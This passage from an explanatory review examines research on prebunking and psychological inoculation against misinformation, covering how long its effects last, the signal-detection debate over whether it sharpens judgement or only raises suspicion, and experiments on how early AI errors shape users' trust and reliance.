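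In the first experiment, participants read a message about a petition that wrongly suggests that scientists disagree about climate change. Some saw the petition immediately afterwards, some about eight days later and some 29 days later. They then estimated what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing global warming. Among people who had read no message, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among those who had just read the message, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%.

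The second experiment tested active inoculation with *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn six common techniques by spreading fake news on an imitation of Twitter. Afterwards, players rated the reliability of misleading posts. The other three experiments used the video about emotional language from the YouTube study, and participants rated both manipulative and neutral posts.

| Prebunking | Effect at once (*d*) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
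| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text about one petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant |
| Video about emotional language (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | not measured | 0.23 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and more than 60% in a month. The game lost about two thirds in nine days, though its remaining effect may still be real, because far fewer people finished the experiment than planned. Both lost their effect fastest at the start, as with most forgetting. Maertens and colleagues found no sign of the growth in resistance over the first few days that McGuire's account would suggest.

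The text, game and video in the table differed in scope as well as format, so their results don't show which format works best. The text dealt with one petition, which was also used in the test. Participants had also read about the scientific consensus, so they could give a good answer just by remembering it. This probably explains why their estimates rose above the starting point, which protection alone would not achieve. The game covered six techniques, while the video covered one, which was tested on posts about many topics. Maertens and colleagues think that narrow lessons last longer because people can more easily remember them and recognise when to apply them.

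The results for the video seem to conflict. In the fifth experiment, most of its effect remained after a month, but Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that without a booster (a later reminder), the effect stopped being significant within two weeks. An early test probably explains the difference. In the third experiment, each person took the test only once, either straight after the video or two weeks later. In the fifth, everyone took it straight after the video and again a month later. Maertens and colleagues count an early test as a kind of booster, since it makes people practise what they have just learned. Practising on ten items may have done a lot to preserve the effect of a 30-second video.

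A month is also not very long. In the paper's published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to the comparison with vaccines, which can protect people for decades, and to the phrase "long-term" in the title. The authors replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term. They kept the title but added a caution that psychological inoculation protects less than a vaccine does and wears off faster.

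### Memory, motivation and boosters

A lesson's effect might fade because the motivation created by threat wears off, or because people forget what they learned. To find out which, Maertens and colleagues gave participants a 12-question test on the lesson's content and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation.

Memory was a better predictor than motivation. In the text experiment, people who had read the message still remembered much more of it after 29 days than people who had never seen it, especially if they had read it twice, but they were no more motivated. In the game experiment, people who remembered more rated misleading posts as less reliable, while motivation seemed to help only by improving memory. These are correlations, however, and people who remember a lesson well may also be more attentive or more able, which would help them on the test anyway.

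The fifth experiment went further by changing what people remembered. All 2,220 participants watched a second video nine days after the first. For people who had first watched the prebunking video, there were four possibilities, which led to these effects on day 29:

- an unrelated video: *d* = 0.23
- the same prebunking video again: *d* = 0.25
- a "threat" booster, with emotional music and warnings about manipulation but no explanation: *d* = 0.26
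- a "memory" booster, which explained the technique again without the music or the warnings: *d* = 0.44

The authors estimate that the memory booster, which gave a second explanation, preserved all of the original effect. The repeated video and the threat booster, which gave a second warning, each preserved about 86% of it, and the unrelated video preserved 78%.

But memory can't fully explain these results. People who watched the same video again did at least as well on the memory test as people who watched the memory booster, but they were hardly better at judging posts than people who had no booster. Maertens and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the new video's explanation was easier to apply, or people were bored by the old video.

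The experiment is also a weak test of motivation, because the threat booster did not make people more motivated. John Banas, a communication researcher who reviewed the paper, doubted that the booster would work. In his view, threat prompts people to think, so they also need something to think about.

In the text experiment, a booster on about day eight raised the effect on day 29 from 0.28 to 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance. In the game experiment, a five-minute version of the game improved memory, but the effect on people's ratings was still not significant three weeks later. So the evidence that boosters can restore a faded effect comes mainly from one video.

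### Election rumours in the United States and Brazil

Two other groups followed people through real elections. They taught people about particular false claims instead of techniques, and measured what people believed instead of whether they could name a technique.

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) studied 3,772 Americans in the weeks before the November 2022 midterms. Some read a warning about false rumours and then four short articles on how officials protect postal votes, drop boxes, voting machines and voter lists. Others read about unrelated subjects such as cooking and hiking. Immediately afterwards, those who had read the warning and articles were more confident in the 2020 and 2022 vote counts than the others, and 75.4% of them accepted Joe Biden as the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 71.8% of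 the others.

The researchers surveyed the same people again in December and January, by which time 54% were still taking part. The results were mixed. In December, people who had read the articles still believed there had been less fraud in 2020 than the others did. In the later surveys, they also gave lower estimates of how many seats in Congress fraud had decided, although the articles had no detectable effect on these estimates at first. With six outcomes and two later surveys, one or two such results could arise by chance. But none of the later estimated effects differed measurably from the first ones, so the data don't show that the effects faded either.

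A parallel experiment with 2,949 people in Brazil in February 2023 had stronger immediate results. Confidence in the 2022 election was 63.4% among people who had read the prebunking articles and 56.6% among people who had not. Those who had read the articles were also better at telling true statements about elections from false ones. The experiment used a single survey, so it did not measure how long the effects lasted.

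In the January survey of the American group, Carey and colleagues also tested the warning's effect by giving some people the articles with the warning and others the articles without it. Belief in false statements was 19.5% among people who read neither the articles nor the warning, 12.3% among those who read both, and 10.6% among those who read only the articles. Only the articles without the warning detectably affected beliefs about fraud and confidence in elections. For most of these outcomes, the difference between the two versions could have been due to chance, so the warning may not have done harm. But it did not help, and among Republicans it weakened the articles' effect on belief in false claims.

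This fits the failure of the threat booster. In both cases people benefited from an explanation, and a warning added little or nothing. Inoculation theory treats threat as half of the treatment, so these results fit the theory poorly.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write the lessons. Just before the November 2024 presidential election, 5,432 registered voters either read an AI-written text or talked with a chatbot. For half of the topics, the content refuted rumours about voter fraud or errors in voter lists. Everyone then read two real articles that spread such rumours and said how credible they found them. The researchers questioned 4,385 participants again one to three weeks later, after the election.

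People who had received the prebunking believed the rumours less, both immediately and in the second survey. Their confidence in the election also rose at first, but this gain later shrank. Linegar and colleagues attribute this to the election result, because supporters of the winning side usually become more confident in the count and supporters of the losing side less confident. That is plausible, so we can't use the second survey to separate forgetting from the effect of the result. Talking to the chatbot reduced belief in the rumours about as much as reading a text, but only one participant in ten read the text, so a modest difference could have been missed.

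### Recognising a trick and checking a claim

The people in these experiments had an easier job than someone using a chatbot at work. They knew they were supposed to judge the item in front of them. In the YouTube, Instagram and European tests of technique recognition, they could also choose from a list that included the right technique. They had nothing else to do, unlike the operators in Berlin, who opened the right readings and still missed the errors in them.

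The viewers were also tested on whether they could recognise a manipulation technique in a headline, which is different from judging whether the headline is true. One of the reviewers of the booster experiments pointed out that a headline can use fear to convey something true, and van der Linden and colleagues agree that emotional content need not be misleading. They describe recognising a technique as only a first step towards resisting it, and they have no data on whether their viewers found the headline any less credible. For AI, false information that uses no manipulation technique matters more. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong information about the airline's policy, the answer did not rely on fear, scapegoats or a false dilemma, so even a customer who remembered all of these videos could have read it and found nothing suspicious.

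The election experiments come closer to the chatbot case because they measured belief in claims. But participants only had to remember facts the lessons had already given them. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer and would have to look it up, and none of these experiments measured whether people did that. Participants could also call a headline manipulative with one tap, whereas a customer who doubts a chatbot has to find the policy page and read it.

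## The dispute over whether prebunking improves judgement or only raises suspicion

Many prebunking experiments report only how people judge false or manipulative items, so they can't distinguish better judgement from blanket distrust. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* has the same limitation. It pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants but covers only how credible people found misleading content and how likely they were to share it.

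Since 2023, three teams have reanalysed the raw data from inoculation experiments using signal detection theory. Two concluded that inoculation makes people more suspicious without improving their judgement. The third, which includes one of the main inoculation researchers, concluded the opposite.

### What an ROC curve shows

Calculating d′ and c requires yes-or-no answers and the assumption that people's impressions of true and false items follow bell curves of equal width. In most of these experiments, participants instead rated each headline on a scale, usually from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses the whole scale and doesn't require the bell-curve assumption.

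An ROC curve plots the share of fake headlines that participants reject (H, on the vertical axis) against the share of true headlines they reject (F, on the horizontal axis). Ideally, F is smaller than H. Counting only a rating of 1 as a rejection gives the first point. Counting ratings of 1 and 2 gives a second point, further up and to the right. A seven-point scale has six such cut-offs and so gives six points. The curve runs through them from the bottom left corner to the top right.

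For someone who can't tell true headlines from fake ones, H equals F at every cut-off and the curve is a straight diagonal. The better a person can tell them apart, the more the curve bows towards the top left. If a person becomes more suspicious but no more discerning, the curve stays the same and their points move along it towards the top right.

The area under the curve measures discrimination, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect judgement. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline got a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting half.

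### Why average ratings can mislead

Most of the original studies compared average ratings. After a lesson, the average for fake headlines may fall a lot and the average for true ones a little. Suspicion alone can produce this pattern, so it isn't enough to show that people have learned something.

For example, the distrustful user in the first section's table rejected a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, and the gap grew from 30 points to 38 although d′ didn't change.

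The same thing happens with ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating equals 1 plus the share of items rated at least 2, the share rated at least 3, and so on up to 7. The difference between the averages for true and fake headlines is therefore the sum of H − F over the six cut-offs, which is the total height of the six points above the diagonal. A bowed curve is close to the diagonal near both corners and furthest from it in the middle. If people start out trusting and become warier, their points move from the lower corner towards the middle, and the difference in averages grows even though the curve hasn't changed.

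### The reanalysis of Bad News and Go Viral!

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) made this argument in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They used data from five papers published from 2019 to 2021, with more than 17,000 participants in total. Four of the papers tested *Bad News*, a game that takes about 15 minutes. The fifth tested *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about three techniques common in Covid-19 misinformation. Participants rated headlines before and after playing, and most of the papers also had a control group that played Tetris or did nothing.

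To measure suspicion, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used an index that runs from −1 for people who accept everything to 1 for people who reject everything. (It therefore rises with suspicion, whereas c, as defined earlier, falls.) These are the pooled changes from before the game to after it, in standard deviations:

| | Players | Control groups | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (could easily be chance) |
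| Suspicion | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (unlikely to be chance) |

The largest of the studies, with 13,564 players in the reanalysis, did show better discrimination, with the area under the curve rising from 0.88 to 0.91. But that test had only two true headlines, which said that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Participants already gave these an average of 6.10 out of 7 before the game, so more suspicion was unlikely to make them doubt either one. The researchers had invented the fake headlines, such as one about a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*, so nobody could be sure about those.

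A later experiment with 198 people used more obscure true headlines, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. Among people who played *Bad News*, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could be chance, while suspicion clearly rose. The original paper reported that players rated fake headlines as less reliable and took this as evidence that the game worked, but it didn't mention the true headlines.

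In the supplement to another of the five papers, Maertens and colleagues (2020) reported that the average rating of true news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 after the game. They called this measure unreliable because it had so few items, and pointed to a related study in which ratings of true news rose. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means that the experiment couldn't have shown that the game left trust in true news intact.

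Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest several reasons why players might become more suspicious. The game may remind them that fake news is common. Or players may learn to spot the techniques but then find them in true news too, because reputable newspapers also write emotional and polarising headlines. The tests may also have contributed. In some of them, 18 of the 21 headlines were fake, and participants may have noticed that "fake" was nearly always the right answer. But this can't fully explain the increase, since control groups took the same tests and their suspicion rose much less. Suspicion also rose in the tests of *Go Viral!*, which had equal numbers of true and fake headlines.

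The added suspicion also seems to wear off. In one experiment it lasted at least 13 weeks, but the participants took several tests during that time. In another, without the extra tests, it was no longer detectable after nine weeks.

### How strong the evidence against learning is

The evidence that the games raised suspicion is fairly strong, but the evidence that they taught nothing is weaker than the paper's title implies. The pooled difference in discrimination is 0.08, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38, so a worthwhile gain remains possible. In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to play either an inoculation game or Tetris. In all four, the area under the curve rose slightly more in the inoculation group, by 0.01 to 0.03. These differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the games had a real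 effect too small for each experiment to detect.

Later tests of *Bad News* look similar. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, tested Canadian students and again found more suspicion and little if any change in discrimination. One study of 1,002 people in India was an exception, with discrimination improving by 0.45 standard deviations. However, all of its participants rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier.

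*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) repeated that study with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. The gain disappeared (the area was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after), and overall suspicion didn't reliably change either. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could have missed a much smaller one.

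Their paper also lists the results of 14 earlier experiments with *Bad News*. Nearly all the estimates for discrimination are above zero, and all except the Indian one are 0.20 or less. In one of these experiments, by Leder and colleagues (2024), some of the 2,558 participants only played the game, while others also did exercises with feedback on whether their judgements were right. Suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations among those who only played and by 0.16 among those who also got feedback. Discrimination rose only among those who got feedback, and by just 0.06.

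### The reply from inoculation researchers

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (online October 2025, print February 2026) answered with a much larger pool of 33 experiments and 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together, so that small, noisy experiments count for less. They conclude that both games and videos consistently improve discrimination without making people more suspicious across the board.

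In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford describes the paper's main graph, where the ROC curve for people who received inoculation lies above the curve for the control groups over the whole range. This pattern would be expected from a real gain in discrimination, but not from a rise in suspicion alone.

Sander van der Linden, who ran the first evaluation of *Bad News* with Jon Roozenbeek and led the Instagram study, is a co-author of the paper. Simchon and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and published their data and code, so anyone who suspects bias in the analysis can check it. Stafford is more worried about the experiments themselves, which all come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as test headlines that are more obviously fake than the fake headlines in circulation tend to be, pooling 33 of them doesn't remove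 it. This is right, but it applies equally to the 2023 reanalysis, because all five of its papers came from the same group. The two teams' disagreement therefore can't be explained by trust in different laboratories.

### A third analysis, with little data on inoculation

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a 2025 preprint, compares several kinds of lesson using individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Its method, network meta-analysis, can compare two treatments that no experiment has tested side by side, as long as researchers have tested each against a control group.

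Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to their elders all made participants more likely to call news false, but none helped them tell true news from false. Prompts to think about accuracy had no significant effect on either outcome. Only financial incentives made participants better at telling true news from false, and they did so without adding suspicion. This suggests that many people could judge headlines better if they made more effort.

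However, the preprint has much less evidence on inoculation than its headline numbers suggest. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation. An extended analysis has 2,711, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback. The researchers also converted every rating into "true" or "false". On scales with a middle option, they treated middle ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing values. Altogether, they lost 27.68% of participants. People who choose the middle option are presumably unsure, and a lesson about misinformation could easily change how many of them there are.

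The preprint also reports that discrimination improved after three to four weeks, but figures in the supplement suggest that this was not a lasting effect of inoculation. Four weeks after the first test, d′ had risen by 0.18 in the control groups. The change in the inoculated groups was 0.22 lower, so they hadn't improved at all. The later headlines may have been easier, or the more capable participants may have been more likely to return.

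### What could explain the clash

| | Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Simchon and colleagues | Network meta-analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | 13 comparisons from five papers | 33 | 30 |
| Lessons | Two games | Games and videos | Many kinds, few of them inoculation |
| What people had to tell apart | True and fake headlines, by reliability or manipulativeness | Reliable and unreliable news | True and false news |
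| Method | Area under the curve, before and after | One hierarchical Bayesian model | d′ and c from true-or-false answers |
| Discrimination | No clear gain | Better | No gain from inoculation |
| Suspicion | Higher | No higher | Higher |

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement about discrimination. If the true effect is small, it will show up in a pool of 37,025 people but not in a handful of experiments with a few dozen people in each group. The two results are then compatible, and the disagreement is about whether such a small gain matters. Sample size can't explain the disagreement about suspicion, because that effect appeared in the smaller pool but not in the larger one.

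Videos may well do better than games, but Simchon and colleagues report an improvement for games too, so the inclusion of videos doesn't settle the dispute either.

A more promising explanation is that participants were judging different things. In the experiments with prebunking videos, they typically rated manipulative and neutral posts. These differ in the feature that the video explains, so someone who has learned to recognise emotional language will tell them apart better. If the same person has to judge whether headlines are true, they will find emotional language in both true and false ones, and may become more suspicious of both without getting better at telling them apart. This fits the difference between the video experiments and the network meta-analysis quite well. It fits less well for *Bad News*, where both sides of the dispute used similar headlines. There, the choice of true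 headlines probably matters more, because each test has only two or three of them and replacing a famous one with an obscure one can change the result.

There is also some evidence that a lesson can improve judgements of truth without making people distrust true statements. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* included a lesson about accuracy, after which people sorted true and false statements, some supporting climate action and others supporting delay. Including both kinds is useful because people also tend to accept whatever suits their own views, as Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*. After the lesson, people were better at rejecting false arguments for delay (by 0.11 standard deviations) and judged true ones much as before, so the lesson does not appear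 to have made them reject every argument for delay. The effect was small and the analysis was exploratory.

The tests of truth are closer to what chatbot users do, and their results are more discouraging, but they provide less data on inoculation.

Another meta-analysis may help resolve the dispute. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* is a plan, registered by Jan Pfänder and colleagues on 2 December 2024, to estimate the effects on d′ and c separately for each experiment and then pool them. The meta-analysis will start from a systematic review of the literature, so it won't depend on one group's experiments, and it will compare different kinds of lesson. The plan contains only simulated data, and no results seem to have been published yet.

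### When most answers are right

Even if a lesson improves discrimination, its value depends on how often people encounter errors. In many of the fairer experiments, half of the items were false, but outside the laboratory most people see far more true news than false. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that a lesson that adds suspicion would probably do more harm than good if millions of people took it. Pfänder and Altay (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Spotting False News and Doubting True News*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news. They see more room to improve people's acceptance of true news than their rejection of false news.

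Most chatbot answers are also right. In a 2025 study that Stafford quotes, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found major accuracy problems in 20% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Models have improved, so the share may now be much lower, and error rates vary a lot between tasks.

Suppose that a lesson raises the share of wrong answers a user rejects by a points and the share of right answers they reject by b points. If p is the share of answers that are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the lesson helps only when

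a ÷ b > (1 − p) ÷ p

If a test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a only has to be larger than b. If 20% of answers are wrong, a has to be more than four times as large as b, and if 5% are wrong, more than 19 times as large.

The 50-second scapegoating video from the European study, where a was about 14 and b about eight, gives a sense of the scale. If a lesson about chatbots had the same effect on which answers people rejected, this would happen with every 100 answers:

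| Share of answers that are wrong | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected | Change in answers handled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 6.4 | −3.6 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 7.6 | −6.9 |

The lesson looks useful in a balanced test but does harm in both of the more realistic cases. It slightly improves people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though not enough to make up for the additional right answers they reject.

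That calculation assumes that people discard the answers they doubt. If they check them instead, a false suspicion wastes only the time the check takes. The earlier assumptions were that a check takes five minutes and reveals any error, and that a wrong answer wastes an hour. On those assumptions, if 20% of answers are wrong, the user makes 9.2 extra checks per 100 answers, which take 46 minutes and save 168. If 5% are wrong, the extra checks take about 42 minutes and save about 42, so the lesson no longer saves the user any time overall.

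## Users who see an AI system fail first

Prebunking researchers choose the examples people see and explain what is wrong with them. Users of AI systems usually come across mistakes by chance and without an explanation, sometimes in the first minute and sometimes after months of good answers. If the timing of the first mistake affects how much people rely on the system later, showing everyone some failures at the start could have lasting effects, good or bad.

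### Why order might matter

Psychologists speak of a primacy effect, or anchoring, when early information counts for more than later information. Someone trying out an AI system forms an estimate of how often it is right, and each answer moves the estimate a little:

new estimate = old estimate + s × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the size of the step. If s is 1/n at the nth answer, the estimate is the plain average of the outcomes so far, so their order doesn't affect the final estimate. If the steps shrink faster than this, later answers move the estimate too little. With steps of 1/n², for example, the first answer still has 51% of the weight after 40 answers, compared with 2.5% in a plain average. If the steps stop shrinking, the latest answers dominate, which is a recency effect.

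If a system never changes, the plain average of all the results a user has seen is the right estimate of its performance, and giving early results more weight is a mistake. Giving recent results more weight can be sensible if the system may have changed, as chatbots often do.

### Insect experts and novices

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested how seeing a system's errors first affects trust, using a simulated image classifier that named insects and their relatives. They analyzed data from 111 people. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the others, mostly computing students, knew little about insects. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs, each with a label and a highlighted area that supposedly explained it. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels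 first, and the rest saw the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

The order had no detectable effect on the novices, who trusted the system too much either way and overestimated its accuracy. It strongly affected the experts. Those who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors came, while those who saw wrong labels first began with low trust and barely regained any, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One expert in the second group noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". Of the 27 experts who saw wrong labels first, 11 said they had distrusted the system throughout, and only eight said their trust had risen.

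Averaged over the session, these 27 experts trusted the system less than each of the other three groups did. The published statistics imply that the combination of order and expertise had a large effect (partial η² = 0.20, meaning that it accounts for 20% of the variation that the other factors leave over). But average trust is a poor test of anchoring. Suppose that an expert has no bias at all and simply tracks the share of labels that have been right so far:

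| Photographs seen | Right labels first | Wrong labels first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 47.5% | 47.5% |

Over all eight ratings, this unbiased expert would average 80% in one order and 17% in the other, so the large gap in average trust could appear without any first-impression effect.

Results from the end of the session provide better evidence. An unbiased expert would end with the same level of trust in both orders, gaining about as much in one as they lost in the other. The experts in the study lost much more trust than they gained, and their final estimates of the system's accuracy still depended on what they had seen first, which looks like primacy. However, the effect of order on a longer trust questionnaire at the end just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

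The experiment provides little evidence about calibrated reliance, because Nourani and colleagues do not report which labels people would have acted on. People also had reason to keep distrusting a classifier that was wrong more than half the time.

The novices' results may matter more for chatbots. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the order made no difference to novices because they couldn't spot the errors, and chatbot users often can't either. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge a language model's written reasoning, participants who flagged an error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if there had been no error. Missing steps were especially hard to notice. In 27.5% of the cases with a missing step, people overlooked it and still reported high trust or agreement, compared with 14.5% of the cases with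 a contradiction.

So just letting people use a system that fails early may not help those who most need a warning. A demonstration can solve this by pointing out the error.

### Fewer mistakes, but a lower opinion of the system

A second experiment from the same group came closer to measuring what people do. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which students used a real system that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. The 110 students in the analysis used it to decide whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Some students started with the first group of rules and others with the second.

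Students who saw the system's weaknesses first got fewer rules wrong overall (partial η² = 0.058, a small to medium effect). But they underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at, and were less sure of these estimates. Explanations of the system's results did not remove either effect.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that seeing the system's weaknesses early made students rely more on themselves, while seeing its strengths early led to overreliance. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure reliance directly or collect trust ratings. Students who saw weaknesses first said they used the system's explanations less. Yet the two groups didn't differ in how many searches they ran or how long they took, so it isn't clear how the first group avoided mistakes. The order of the rules also determined when students did the harder ones, and the group that did them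 last may simply have been tired.

The count of mistakes also combines wrong results that students accepted with right results they rejected. Half the rules concerned weaknesses, so wariness was more likely to help than it would be with a system that is nearly always right.

In *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose between the forecasts of a statistical model and those of a human. People who had watched the model make errors became less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. This underreliance made their forecasts less accurate. Because they had to choose one forecaster or the other, participants could not accept the model's good forecasts and reject its bad ones. The experiments therefore show that seeing errors can discourage people from relying on a useful system, but not whether it makes them better at telling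 when the system is wrong.

### How far trust recovers after confident errors

Chatbots often sound confident when they are wrong. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game to study the effect of such errors. A simulated question-answering system gave an answer and a confidence percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers and had to rely mostly on the confidence score.

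In the control group, the score was a useful guide on all 60 questions. Other groups had ten such questions, then a run of confident wrong answers, and then useful scores again for the rest of the game. The errors thus came early but not first. The results below are from after the run of errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
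| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five errors, people's judgement of the system largely recovered. Late in the game they were right about it almost as often as the control group, but they still bet 22% less. Because smaller bets mean smaller winnings, their lost confidence cost them more than the slight difference in judgement did. A single error had no statistically reliable effect on bets.

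Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the system. However, people could also bet that an answer was wrong, so a small bet means that they were unsure of their verdict, not that they rejected the answer. Being unsure is reasonable when the only clue has just been misleading several times in a row, but they were slow to notice that it had become reliable again. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show how long the effect would last in ordinary use.

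Another version of the game mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, so more than half of the loss of confidence spread to a subject where the system had made no confident errors. In Berlin, by contrast, operators who had experienced missed alarms did not check the system's diagnoses any more carefully. The two experiments measured different things, but together they raise the possibility that distrust spreads from one kind of task to another more easily than careful checking does, which would be a problem for prebunking.

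### Larger experiments with milder failures

Several other experiments found weaker order effects or none. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people a simulated face detector whose accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. Participants noticed whether accuracy was rising or falling, but the researchers found no effect on their trust at the end.

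However, the half of participants who had to correct the detector's errors by hand, supposedly to help it improve, trusted it less, even when it did improve. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that working on the errors made them more memorable. Active forms of prebunking, in which people would look for an AI system's mistakes themselves, may carry the same risk. The extra effort may teach people more about the errors, but it could also make the errors seem more common than they are.

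*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments. In them, 713 people checked boxes that a fictitious classifier had drawn around faces in blurred photographs. They had six seconds to confirm or move each box. In the first experiment, the classifier's accuracy either rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40% or stayed at 60%. The order made almost no difference to how accurately people corrected the boxes or how they rated the classifier.

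On difficult photographs, people who saw most of the errors early followed the classifier's wrong boxes slightly less. Their final boxes overlapped the wrong ones by 19% on average, compared with 24% in both other groups. Pesenti and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a small primacy effect. That may still overstate the effect, because this group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, while the group with falling accuracy saw only four of them there. The comparison is therefore mostly between early and late judgements, and the group with falling accuracy may have been following a system that had worked well up to then.

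In the second experiment, people completed one session with a classifier that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate. They then heard that the classifier had been updated, and all completed the same second session at 60% accuracy. The three groups now agreed with the classifier almost equally often (63%, 62% and 61%). Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update. This is evidence that early failures don't have to cause permanent distrust, but it is less encouraging for prebunking, because developers update chatbots often and users may decide that a lesson about the old version no longer applies.

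Late errors can also reduce trust the most. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with at most one false alarm. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.11 if the error came first and 3.01 if it came last. The difference is small, but trust dropped to 2.72 if the error came last and was serious. People rated their trust only once, soon after the last image, so a late error was still fresh in their minds.

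Earlier studies of other algorithms don't settle whether the timing of an error matters. In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023) report two experiments in which the effect of a large error depended on whether it came early or late. Nourani and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of the paper, say that early errors reduced reliance, while late ones reduced it only temporarily. But when Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people assess 14 legal cases with an algorithm's advice, trust fell after both early and late errors.

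Much of the disagreement between studies may be due to how much early failure users saw. The insect experts who kept their distrust had seen 21 wrong labels in a row. When 60% of the early results were wrong, the effect was small at best, and when 30% were wrong, Honeycutt and colleagues couldn't detect one. The studies differ in many other ways, but a lesson that shows two or three failures is much closer to the milder experiments.

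No known experiment varies the order of a language model's errors while keeping their number the same. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) instead varied how many errors people saw from a generative AI tool and whether these occurred on easy or hard tasks. People who saw more errors used the tool less. The difficulty of the tasks where errors occurred did not significantly affect use, although it did affect how well people expected the tool to perform. People became more reluctant in general, but did not clearly learn when to rely on the tool.

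### What low and high trust do to decisions

If early failures mainly lower trust, their effect on reliance depends on how lower trust changes people's decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured both trust and decisions. Each layperson answered 30 school science questions, and each doctor diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each problem, they gave a first answer, saw advice from a simulated AI system, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

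These ratings predicted what people did on the next problem when they and the system disagreed. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. In signal detection terms, this looks like a moving response criterion. A lesson that did nothing but lower trust would therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance. (The link is a correlation, however. Some people may be both more trusting and less knowledgeable, and the size of the effect could partly reflect such differences.)

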